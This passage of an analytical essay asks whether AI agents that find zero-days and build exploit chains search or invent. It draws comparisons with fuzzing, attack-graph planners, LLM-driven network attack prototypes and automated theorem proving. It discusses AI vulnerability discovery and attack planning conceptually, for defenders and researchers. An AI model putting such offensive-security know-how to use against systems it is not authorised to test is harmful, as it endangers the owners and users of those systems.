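FFmpeg also had more flaws to find. Mythos Preview's search there took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and found several important vulnerabilities in addition to the 16-year-old one. In June 2026, the security company depthfirst reported that its agent had found another 21, the oldest of them 23 years old, according to Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE*. The article relies on the company's own disclosure, and Anthropic may have already found some of the 21 without making them public. If most were new, several hundred runs of a strong model had left many of FFmpeg's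 flaws unfound.

These results show that agents find flaws that fuzzers miss, but exaggerate the agents' overall advantage. Fuzzers had already searched the code, and developers had fixed the flaws that turned up, so those that remained were the ones fuzzers find hardest. A fairer test would give a fuzzer and an agent the same new code and the same amount of money, then count the flaws that only one of them found. The fuzzer might well find more of the simple flaws, since it can often try more than a thousand inputs per second.

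The two methods also overlap. nebelwelt describes an agent's work as a series of stages, each similar to an older kind of security tool. The agent first reads the code and lists possible flaws, much like static analysis, which examines a program without running it. It then works out an input that reaches each suspected flaw. This resembles symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead to a chosen line. Finally, the agent varies that input until it triggers the flaw, as a fuzzer would. By this stage it has chosen a target and found a way to reach it, so it has far fewer possibilities to try.

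### What carries over to agents

Agents make too few attempts to succeed through sheer numbers, as fuzzers do. AFL needed several hundred million attempts to produce one blank image, whereas Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD with about a thousand runs, averaging under $20 each. An agent can make many small tests within a run, but still far fewer than a fuzzer. This counts only against the simplest version of the search view, in which attempts are random. Heelan and Ptacek both assume that the model's knowledge makes its attempts much better than that.

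The growing effort needed to find new flaws is more likely to carry over to AI agents. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same code are also random samples, and some flaws are surely much easier for it to find than others. If the differences are as extreme as they are for fuzzers, each further flaw will require a multiple of the previous number of runs, while flaws the agent has already found will take few runs to find again. The AI Security Institute observed continued gains with larger token budgets, which is compatible with this rule because it predicts that gains continue but take more and more tokens. A better model, like a better fuzzer, could then often find some flaws that the earlier one found very rarely.

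In another experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 coverage-guided fuzzers in parallel, each with its own private collection of inputs. These did not do much better than 32 fuzzers with no coverage guidance, but they did far better when they shared their discoveries. Separate runs of an agent also usually start without any of the findings from earlier runs. A harness that passed those findings on might achieve more for less money than one that only added runs, although it might also make every run search the same places.

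The Good-Turing estimate could also help defenders decide when to stop searching. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs with the same instructions, and 30 of the flaws it finds turn up in only one run each. The next run should then find an average of 0.03 new flaws, which is about one per 33 runs, or $670 at $20 a run. But the estimate would apply only to that model, harness and set of instructions. Even if the rate fell almost to zero, a defender could still be vulnerable to an attacker with a different model, just as FFmpeg's many years of fuzzing did not protect it from a search that began by reading the code. This makes it harder to show, as Holley hopes to for Firefox, that defenders can find all the flaws.

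Fuzzing offers the least guidance about exploit chains. A fuzzer's task ends when the program crashes, and code coverage does not measure an attacker's progress toward controlling the program. An agent building a chain needs other feedback, such as a test of whether it has gained each primitive. With such tests, it can work through the chain in small steps, as AFL did with the JPEG format.

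## What attack-graph planning shows about combining known steps

An attack planner, unlike a fuzzer, starts from known steps and finds ways an attacker could link them. Its developers write down every step it may use, so anything new in its answer must come from how it combined them. With a language model, nobody can be as sure that a new result came only from combining known steps.

The planners grew out of attack graphs. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths through a system that end with the intruder reaching a goal. Swiler and Phillips introduced the idea in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998) to find the paths that are most likely to succeed or take the least effort.

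### Facts, actions and goals

A planner works from a list of facts, each true or false, such as "the attacker can log in to the mail server", and a library of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the attacker can take it, and effects, which change some of the facts. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to a goal. Researchers usually write the facts, actions and goal in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

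Suppose there are five facts, A to E, and four actions:

| Action | Needs | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | A | C |
| 3 | B and C | D |
| 4 | D | E |

The attacker starts with A and wants E. No single action is enough, because only action 4 adds E and it needs D. The four actions reach E in only two of their 24 possible orders, 1-2-3-4 and 2-1-3-4. Whoever wrote the actions may never have thought of either sequence.

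The graph of this attack has six states, from A alone up to all five facts. A defender can use it to see that removing any one of the four actions would keep the attacker from E. Choosing which actions to remove is harder on a large network. Sheyner and Wing note in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* that finding the smallest set of defences is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

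### The cost of trying every combination

Five yes-or-no facts allow 2⁵, or 32, states. Fifty allow 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. At a million states a second, a program would need over 35 years to check them all.

Red teams, who test an organisation's defences by attacking them, used to draw attack graphs by hand. Oleg Sheyner and colleagues, in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), called this impractical for graphs of more than a hundred nodes and used model checking instead. A model checker explores the states a system can reach and looks for any that break a rule. If the rule is that the intruder never reaches the goal, every violation is an attack. The method was slow. In one test, an intruder had eight exploits to use against two servers behind a firewall, and the graph took two hours to generate.

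Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik avoided this problem the same year by assuming that an attacker never loses anything once gained, which is called the monotonicity assumption. With 50 possible facts, an attacker can then add a fact at most 50 times. A program can go through the action library, add every fact that is now within reach, and repeat until a pass adds nothing. In the example above, the first pass adds B and C, the second D and the third E. With 1,800 actions, 50 passes take only 90,000 checks.

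Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, points out that Ammann and colleagues had reinvented delete relaxation, an AI planning method that ignores everything an action would delete. Hoffmann notes that finding an attack under this assumption takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem, but finding an optimal attack is still NP-complete.

The assumption can also lead an analysis to report attacks that would fail. Suppose that actions 1 and 2 in the example each destroy A, perhaps because each exploit crashes the service it relies on. The attacker can then get B or C but not both, and so cannot reach E. A monotonic analysis would still report a route to E. A defender may prefer too many warnings to too few, but the analysis also cannot represent an attack whose purpose is to crash something.

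MulVAL, one of the best-known attack-graph tools, represents actions as logical rules and derives whatever follows from them. *AEGIS* (2026), which uses language models to generate attack paths for defence exercises, criticises such tools for relying on existing vulnerability data without checking whether the flaws are exploitable. This is a serious weakness because experts are bad at judging exploitability by inspection, and one wrong entry can make a tool report a false attack path or miss a real one.

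### Whether the plans surprised the experts

In *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005) used a general-purpose planner to predict how a malicious employee might attack an organisation from inside. Their description of a small office covered four computers, a firewall, a secret document, rooms, keys, email and colleagues who trusted one another too readily. It included 56 kinds of action, and a typical problem used 200 to 300 facts.

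The planner's first attack took 28 steps. The employee, Bob, waited for an administrator to log in, picked up the password from the network traffic and used it to give himself access to the document. Boddy and colleagues changed the firewall to prevent this, and the planner then found a plan in which Bob read the document over a colleague's shoulder. They kept closing routes until the planner found no more, by which point it had found seven attacks. When they added the administrator as a second conspirator, it found two more. The plans were 18 to 44 steps long, and the slowest took less than five seconds to find.

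Boddy and colleagues rejected planners that start with an outline of an attack and fill in the details, because they were interested in "novel combinations of actions". In a companion paper, *Automated Vulnerability Analysis Using AI Planning* (2005), Harp, Gohde and colleagues explain that such outlines reflect how the people who write them already think about attacks. If an outline has the attacker scan the network, then take control of a machine, then install a back door, the planner will never find an attack that skips the scan. The researchers' own planner had no fixed order. It required a user to log in before sending an email, but the user could send one at any point after that.

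Neither paper reports that a plan surprised anyone. Experts from the US intelligence community helped build the model and reviewed it. In their recorded comments, they called the level of detail appropriate but the office too small and the plans too short to be realistic. Harp and colleagues say only that the system might "possibly discover" new courses of action.

The planner was unlikely to find anything surprising in an office with four computers and three people, which an expert can keep in mind. Boddy and colleagues had put the weaknesses there on purpose, and they gave the plans names such as "Shoulder Surfing", "Misdirected Email" and "Spoofed Instructions", tricks that any security expert would recognise. A planner has a better chance of finding something unexpected on a network too large for anyone to think through.

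The same office later became a standard test for planning programs, and the results show how much a plan depends on what the planner is told to minimise. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) reports that a search that ignored action costs often had the attacker walk into other people's offices or email them viruses. When risky actions were given higher costs, there were lower-cost plans that were more complex and made "sophisticated use of software". Both kinds of plan came from the same library of actions, though someone who read only the second kind might credit the planner with greater ingenuity.

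New combinations are also easy to produce and mostly worthless. Boddy and colleagues found that a planner asked for more attacks tends to return the one it already has with irrelevant steps added, such as opening an unrelated program halfway through. Each version is a new sequence, but the researchers had no automatic way to recognise plans that differed in an interesting way, so a person had to decide. Counting the new combinations in AI-built chains would have the same problem.

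### Attack planning at Core Security

A plan on paper may fail on a real network. In *Attack Planning in the Real World*, Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013) connected a planner to Core Impact, Core Security's commercial tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission. Core Impact translated its own exploits into PDDL actions, passed them to the planner and then carried out the plan.

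Core Impact had about 700 exploits at the time, of which nearly 300 worked over a network. Each exploit needed a separate action for every operating system version it could attack, so the library contained about 1,800 actions. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) reports that earlier programs had mostly handled fewer than 20 machines. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues planned an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds.

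Lucangeli Obes and colleagues found that long attacks took only a little more time to plan than short ones, and no more memory. They tested routes with up to 20 pivots, where the attacker uses one captured machine to attack the next, and the longest plans had more than 60 steps. Doubling the number of exploits from 120 to 240 increased the planning time by 124% with one planner and 163% with another.

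The planner found these plans quickly because it never builds the whole attack graph and because it estimates how far each state is from the goal. To make that estimate, it solves an easier version of the problem, in which nothing gained is ever lost, and uses the length of the solution. This is heuristic search of the kind Newell and Simon described, with a rule of thumb that the program computes itself.

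The other reason is that the problem was simpler than it looked. Hoffmann observes that each exploit in this library needs one captured machine and yields another. Planning the best attack on a single target is therefore the same as finding the shortest route on a map, and fast methods for doing that have existed for decades. Finding this 60-step plan takes no more insight than a satellite navigation system uses to plan a long drive.

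### What the planning models leave out

Hoffmann, who had worked with Core Security on its planner, lists the model's assumptions. The planner is given the connections between machines and the software each one runs, and neither changes during the attack. The attacker never loses control of a machine, and every action is a hop from one machine to another.

Real attackers start out knowing very little about the network. Core Security dealt with this by scanning the network first and giving the planner the most plausible description of it. Hoffmann and colleagues tried a more accurate approach, in which the planner assigns a probability to every possible configuration and updates it after each observation. This lets the planner decide when to gather more information. But the calculations were infeasible for more than one machine, so the team had to plan the attack on each machine separately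 and combine the results.

A compromise is to give each exploit a fixed chance of success, but Hoffmann points out a problem with repeated attempts. Suppose an exploit works on 30% of machines that look like the target. A planner that treats attempts as independent will calculate a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. But whether the exploit works usually depends on how the machine is set up. If it fails once, it will probably fail every time, so the chance of success stays near 30%. Hoffmann's remedy is to allow each exploit only one attempt per machine. Estimates of pass@k for AI agents can be wrong for the same reason, because a model that fails a task once may fail it every time.

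The models also omit most of what people do. Hoffmann thinks a realistic imitation of a human hacker would need common sense, for instance to guess passwords, and the ability to deceive people in conversation. Core Security's customers were still satisfied with the simple version because they used it mainly to find which parts of a large network needed attention.

Harp and colleagues say that when a complete search fails, there is "provably" no way to reach the goal within the model. Hoffmann replies, in effect, that the restriction to the model matters most. A planning model is a rough sketch of the network's weaknesses, so failing to find an attack in it does not prove that the network is safe.

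### New combinations from a fixed library

With 56 kinds of action, there are about 9 × 10⁴⁸ possible sequences of 28 actions. That is too many for anyone to list, so a planner can easily return one that its developers never considered. But it can use only the actions in its library, so it can reach no higher than the second of the four levels of novelty, a new combination of known techniques.

Adding an action can be hard because existing actions may also need to change. Boddy and colleagues give the example of an attacker who recovers secrets from the part of a disk that a computer uses as overflow memory. The new action needs a new fact, that a secret is in that part of the disk. Every existing action that might leave a secret there, such as an email program storing a password, then needs a new effect. Someone has to notice that ordinary activities leave traces that nobody had thought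 worth recording. The colour argument for the mutilated chessboard also depended on tracking something that the original description left out.

The limit is stricter when the library divides an attack into larger actions. In Core Security's library, an action is a complete exploit, so the planner could never find a new way of exploiting a flaw. If the actions were single processor instructions, every possible exploit, including those experts would call new techniques, would be a combination of known actions. GPT-5.2's chain of seven function calls in Heelan's hardest task looks like a combination of known actions if each action is a function call, and possibly like a new technique if each action is a whole exploit.

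Boddy and colleagues found that describing actions at the level of individual system calls made plans far harder to generate and filled them with tedious detail. When the actions were too coarse, the planner produced two-step plans in which the attacker gains full control of the server and then reads the document. People used their judgement to choose a level in between, and much of the insight in the finished plans came from that choice. An AI agent that writes its own exploits has to find a useful level itself, and this may be a large part of what stronger models do better.

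### Standing in for unknown exploits

Defenders can plan for undiscovered flaws without inventing an exploit. Harp and colleagues let an analyst add an action that takes over a particular privileged program, although no flaw in it is known. The planner then works out what an attacker could do with such a flaw.

A measure called k-zero-day safety applies this idea to a whole network. It assumes that any exposed program might have an unknown vulnerability, or zero-day, and k is the smallest number of different zero-days an attacker would need to reach a given target. If a database sits behind a web server and the two run different software, an attacker with no known way in might need one zero-day for each, so k is 2. If both depend on the same vulnerable program, one zero-day may be enough for both, and k falls to 1.

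The stand-in actions include what an exploit would need and provide, but not how it would work. They are enough to compare two network designs, but they don't measure how hard the missing exploits would be to create. A network with k = 3 might be compromised sooner than one with k = 2 if its three programs are badly written.

The measure also covers only the kinds of surprise its designers allowed for. If a model assumes that programs on the same machine cannot affect one another's memory, a discovery like Rowhammer makes it wrong, unless the model already includes a placeholder for that barrier failing. AI agents that find zero-days cheaply are a different problem, because k treats each unknown flaw as a substantial obstacle. An attacker who can find one in most programs for a few thousand dollars may not be much deterred by needing three.

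### Language models joined to planners

Language models could remove the planner's main limitation by supplying actions that its library lacks, but whether they do depends on what designers use them for.

In some systems, the language model helps write the planner's library of actions. *From Sands to Mansions* (2024) combines language models with classical planning, and describes the action sets in earlier work as too abstract or too limited to reflect real attacks. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses language models to write attack paths in PDDL. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026) draws on a public collection of small tests that each reproduce a known attacker technique. A library built from such material can be much larger than a handwritten one, and a planner may find combinations in it that no one has seen, but the individual actions have all been documented before.

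In Incalmo, the language model chooses among high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or taking over a machine, and other software turns each choice into commands. This greatly reduces the detailed work the model must do, in which a small error could ruin the attack. It also means the model mostly selects and orders steps that the designers provided, much as a planner does, though it can use general knowledge to decide which steps look promising.

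*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) describes a prototype that replaces the planner with a language model. The model keeps a written tree of tasks, which starts empty. It drafts an initial plan, picks a task and passes it to a second component that runs the commands, then revises the tree based on the results. No library restricts what the model may propose, so it could propose a new action, though most of its proposals probably still come from techniques in its training text.

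With this freedom, language models lose the guarantees that a planner offers. A classical planner never proposes an action whose preconditions are false, and it can establish that no plan exists. According to *AEGIS*, language models forget what they have tried and struggle to back out of a failed approach. They also make things up. A false action is especially harmful in a planner's library, because the planner will build a logically perfect plan around it. Until someone runs the action, it is impossible to tell a new technique from a hallucination. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* argues for keeping planning, execution and verification separate, which at least makes it possible to see which of them failed.

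However, *AEGIS* points out that real exploits take minutes to run, whereas a planner can test a step in its model within milliseconds. An agent on a live network can therefore explore far fewer sequences than a planner and needs better judgement about which to try.

The clearest cases of language models supplying actions missing from a planner's library come from exploit development. In planning terms, each newly found zero-day is a new action with its own preconditions and effects. Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in its targets and turn them into primitives before it could combine them. In ExploitGym, agents often broke in through a flaw other than the one Wang and colleagues had given them, which a planner with a fixed library could not have done. These agents do more than choose among given steps, though an action missing from the library is not necessarily a new kind of action.

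Tests on simulated networks, such as AISI's, measure how far an agent gets, but they don't show whether it found a new step or ordered known ones well. Researchers could use a planner to build a network on which a complete search of all documented techniques finds no route to the goal, then let an agent attack it. If the agent reached the goal, it must have used an action or a fact missing from the planner's library, and experts could examine that one step instead of the whole chain.

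## What automated theorem proving shows about search and new ideas

A mathematical proof is structured much like an attack plan. It starts from accepted facts, applies permitted steps and ends at a goal, and each step can build on earlier ones. Software can also reliably check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for computer-readable proofs.

Novelty is easier to judge in mathematics than in hacking, because mathematicians publish their methods while exploit developers keep many techniques to themselves. Specialists in mathematics usually know what their colleagues have tried, so they can often tell whether an idea is new. Mathematicians have also been debating whether computers can be creative since long before language models existed.

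### An ancient proof credited to a computer

Around 1960, word spread that a computer had found a new proof that if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite them are also equal. Euclid had proved this by extending the equal sides and drawing more lines. Later textbooks prove it by splitting the triangle down the middle and showing that the halves match.

The new proof adds no lines to the triangle. Call the corners A, B and C, with AB equal to AC, and compare triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. Side AB of the first equals side AC of the second, side AC of the first equals side AB of the second, and both have the same angle at A. When two triangles match in two sides and the angle between them, their remaining sides and angles match too, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

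No computer found this proof, though popular accounts often credit the geometry program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in the 1950s. Many people took the proof as a sign that computers could be creative, according to ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012). The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in a 1981 interview that he had produced it himself by simulating on paper what a machine might do, according to Michael Deakin's history of the proof, *From Pappus to today* (2016). Pappus of Alexandria had already found it around 320 AD, so in Boden's terms, the idea may have been new to Minsky but was not new in history.

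Minsky's remark explains why the proof looked inspired. A program can find it without inspiration by testing every possible match between triangles. A triangle's corners can be paired with the same three corners in six ways. One changes nothing, and one of the other five, the mirror image, gives the proof. People tend to overlook it because they think of matching as comparing two separate triangles. A program that tests every match will reach it routinely, so an answer can surprise experts merely because they would not have looked there.

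### Eight days on the Robbins conjecture

In 1996, a computer really did prove something that mathematicians could not. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins proposed that three equations are enough to produce all the laws of this algebra. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum do not matter. The third is

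n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

The equation holds for ordinary logic. The first term inside the outer brackets means "neither x nor y" and the second means "y but not x". Joined by "or", they mean "not x", and negating that gives x. It is harder to prove the reverse, that anything obeying the three equations must obey every other Boolean law. Robbins could not prove it, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

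*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how EQP, a program at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, proved the Robbins conjecture. Around 1980, Larry Wos of Argonne had suggested that Steve Winker look for extra conditions that would make the conjecture true. Winker found several and showed by hand, with hints from earlier computer searches, that finding two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C) would be enough. EQP then had to prove that such a pair always exists. It assumed the opposite and derived consequences until it reached a contradiction, which took about eight days.

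EQP's search was mechanical, but rules of thumb guided it. It repeatedly matched one equation against part of another and substituted. Because the order and grouping of terms do not matter, two short expressions can match in a vast number of ways. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives an example with 1,044,569 possible matches, which one of McCune's rules of thumb cuts to 139. The rule could in principle discard a match that the proof needs, but McCune accepted that risk to narrow the search about 7,500-fold at such points.

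The finished proof was only 15 lines long. In *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, Beeson quotes the *New York Times* as writing that it "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Beeson himself compares the search to shovelling a lot of dirt and gravel to find a diamond. Wos, who had worked on automated reasoning since the early 1960s, called the result a sign of "reasoning power", according to Argonne National Laboratory.

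These judgements are based on the result, not on how EQP reached it. The proof was impressive because people had failed to find one for six decades, and it looked elegant because it was short. But McCarthy's definition of a creative solution requires a new concept, and EQP introduced none. The best candidate is Winker's condition, which came from a person. The case is still good evidence for the search view, because a search of known moves, with a well-chosen intermediate goal and a good way of discarding useless steps, solved a problem that excellent mathematicians had failed to solve.

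### Extra points in olympiad geometry

Geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, allow a more controlled test. Many of them become easy once someone adds the right point to the diagram, and contestants see finding that point as the step that takes inspiration. Researchers can leave the rest of the proof to a mechanical procedure and change only how a program chooses the extra points.

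AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, works in three steps:

1. A deduction engine applies a fixed set of rules to the diagram until it can derive nothing more. It also solves equations between angles, lengths and ratios.
2. If the required statement is not among the results, a language model suggests an extra point, such as the midpoint of two existing points.
3. The engine runs again on the enlarged diagram, and the system repeats these steps until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

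The engine searches everything that follows from the points it has. Adding a point lets it derive statements about lines and circles that were not in the diagram before. The language model, trained on 100 million artificial problems, seemed to supply the insight by proposing these points. "Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations" reports that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 olympiad problems in a set called IMO-30, while a version with handwritten rules for adding points solved 18.

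In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with random choice. Their engine solved 15 of the 30 problems without adding points to the diagram and 25 when it added them at random. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs assumed without justification that three points lay on a line, so they credit AlphaGeometry with 24.

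They then built HAGeo, which uses simple rules of thumb and no neural network. It makes a numerical drawing of the problem and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint falling on a circle that has no obvious connection with it. HAGeo treats these points as promising, picks among them at random, and adds some purely random points. It solved 28 of the 30 problems.

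Duan and colleagues thought IMO-30 too small and too easy, so they collected 409 problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated from 1 (easiest) to 7 (hardest). The table shows how many each method solved.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | Random, 8,192 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
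| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

Random points did at least as well as the language model at every level of difficulty. But the engines also differed, so this result does not show that the model's suggestions were worse than random. Duan and colleagues used an engine that runs about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle one point defined in two different ways. They chose 2,048 attempts to roughly match AlphaGeometry's number of runs, but each of their runs could get further before its time limit. A cleaner test would give the language model's suggestions to the faster engine.

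The comparison between random points and HAGeo does not have this problem. Making four times as many random attempts solved 14 more problems, while using HAGeo to choose the points solved 59 more with no extra attempts. The difference was largest in the middle of the range. On problems rated 4 to 5, HAGeo solved 29 with 2,048 attempts, while random choice solved 18 with 8,192.

Random guessing works on easy problems but fails on hard ones because the chance of success falls steeply as a proof needs more particular points. For example, a program might add six points to a diagram in each attempt, chosen at random from 100 candidates. If the proof needs one particular point, each attempt has a 6% chance of including it, so 2,048 attempts are almost certain to succeed. If it needs three, the chance per attempt falls to one in 8,085, which gives a 22% chance of success in 2,048 attempts and 64%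 in 8,192. If it needs all six, the chance per attempt is about one in 1.2 billion, and a few thousand more attempts make no practical difference.

These results favour the view that insight is a form of search. Choosing constructions at random from a short list often works, even though adding a point enlarges the space of possible statements and so seemed different from searching it. HAGeo's search for coincidences is a good example of Newell and Simon's heuristic search. But people wrote the list, which consists of midpoints, reflections, perpendiculars, intersections and similar constructions. Neither method could solve a problem that needed a kind of construction missing from the list, however many attempts it made.

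Language models were of some use for the task. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the improved system solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. It also solved all 30 problems in IMO-30. Part of the improvement came from a broader formal language rather than from ideas. The first system could express only 66% of the problems, and the second could express 88%. If the second system had solved the same proportion of expressible problems as the first, its score would have risen to about 72%. The remaining 12 points came from better solving, to which a faster engine and better training data both contributed.

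Tests of AI hackers could mislead in the same way as the AlphaGeometry comparison. AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems and its baseline solved 18, which made the language model look essential, but a stronger simple method closed most of that gap. Evaluations of exploit development rarely include a comparable baseline, such as a program that tries known techniques in random order with the same tools and verifier.

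### Twenty-two million implications

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a much larger experiment in dividing work between machines and people, which the mathematician Terence Tao started in 2024. The project studies sets with a single operation that gives a result for each pair of elements. The participants took the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. That made 22,028,942 questions.

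For example, x∘y = y∘x does not imply (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z), as a table with two elements shows. Let x∘y be 0 if x and y are both 1, and 1 otherwise. Then x∘y always equals y∘x, but (0∘0)∘1 is 0 while 0∘(0∘1) is 1.

Search does very well here because one table can settle many questions. If a table obeys 500 of the laws and breaks the other 4,194, it disproves 500 × 4,194 implications, or about 2.1 million, at once. There are only 16 tables with two elements and 19,683 with three, but about 4.3 billion with four and 3 × 10¹⁷ with five, so programs can soon test only some of them. Many true implications also follow from others, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Small tables and standard theorem provers settled nearly all the questions.

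A few implications were harder to settle. Some are false even though they hold in every finite table, so a program could test finite tables forever without disproving them. The participants had to construct infinite tables, for instance by finding a rule for filling in one entry after another without breaking the first law. They devised several new constructions in the process, eventually answered every question, and verified the answers in Lean.

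Search settled almost all of the project's questions, but the mathematical interest lay mostly in the few that searching harder in the same place could not settle. Counts of AI-built exploits could mislead in the same way. Even if nearly every chain in a collection uses familiar techniques, it might still contain a few that could not have been produced by combining those techniques, and those few would matter most to a defender who relies on a hard barrier.

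### The idea that two experts had already tried

The AI proofs of 2026 are more comparable to recent exploits because language models found both. Specialists have explained in unusual detail where one of these proofs came from.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades, nobody improved either exponent. Researchers came to assume that nobody could, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

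Their reasons were fairly weak. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reproduces a note from two years earlier. The note gives two reasons for believing the 3SUM assumption: many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and the writer thought there was none.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute both assumptions. They credit Claude with discovering the algorithm, which they then simplify and strengthen. The exponents fall to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the steps even if the algorithm added no overhead, and its overhead is enormous. The result matters because it breaks a barrier that a whole field had treated as solid.

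Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose one matrix has N rows and D columns and the other has D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. Their product has N² entries, but answering the question requires at most N²/√D of them. Calculating these one at a time takes about N²√D operations, while known fast methods calculate the whole product in about N² operations. Both are too slow, because improving the exponent for 3SUM requires fewer than N² operations by a definite margin.

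Fast methods go back to Volker Strassen, who found in 1969 how to multiply two 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of the obvious method's eight. Applying the trick to blocks, then to blocks within those blocks, produces a branching tree with the multiplications at the tips. Claude's algorithm computes only the tips needed for the wanted entries. This would not work well with most known tricks of this type, but it does with an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 and Don Coppersmith built into a method for long, thin grids in 1982. In that identity, each entry has one tip to itself and shares all its others with many entries, so a small selection of entries needs relatively few tips, and the amount of computation falls to about N²/D^0.063.

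Almost every part of this was old. The identity and Coppersmith's method had been in print for over forty years. The conversions from 3SUM and shortest paths came from papers that used them to argue that the grid question must be hard. The new step was to prune the tree, though Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that they had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

Virginia Vassilevska Williams had been recommending the approach to students for years. One of them, Shyan Akmal, tried it on several more identities and wrote up the attempts in March 2023. Nobody pursued it after that. When Claude's proof appeared, Vassilevska Williams gave Akmal's notes to two models that Anthropic had already released, along with Coppersmith's paper and a paper stating some related conjectures. Each model disproved the conjectures in under half an hour. A second request produced the algorithm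 that refutes both assumptions when combined with the known conversions. Vassilevska Williams concluded that she and Akmal had been about an hour of Claude's time away from the result.

The same models failed without the notes. Each had three attempts at disproving the conjectures with only the two published papers, and in one attempt the model decided that no disproof existed along that route. This suggests that the models lacked only the idea of pruning, but three failures each are weak evidence, since a model that succeeded 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about once in 16. The models that succeeded also had an easier task than the experts, because Vassilevska Williams knew by then that Coppersmith's paper held the right identity. The experts' task had also included choosing it from the whole literature, which they had failed to do.

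The unreleased model that made the discovery presumably never saw Akmal's notes, so it had to find the approach on its own and keep trying until it reached an identity that worked. This is better evidence for the insight view than most benchmark scores, because a stronger model got past a step where weaker models got stuck. But specialists already had the central idea and the model completed the work, as with the V8 exploit that two experts had abandoned as too complex.

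### What mathematicians say about other AI proofs

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that square grids were essentially the best arrangement. According to OpenAI, the model produced an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs, by a margin that grows as a power of n.

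Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts called the method "clever" and "elegant". The method drew on algebraic number theory, which studies generalisations of the whole numbers. One specialist quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* said that number theory could reveal much more about such questions than people had suspected, and expected number theorists to turn to other open problems in geometry. Erdős had already used number theory to count the distances in a square grid, so the connection was known, but it extended further than expected. On the scale used for exploit chains, the method looks like a new combination that others can reuse, which places it between the second and third levels of novelty.

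A common explanation for such successes is that experts had stopped looking. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. The instructions behind one of OpenAI's proofs, which had the model divide its work among up to 64 agents, suggest that persistence also mattered. Sutherland says that most of the text was there to make the model put in enough effort.

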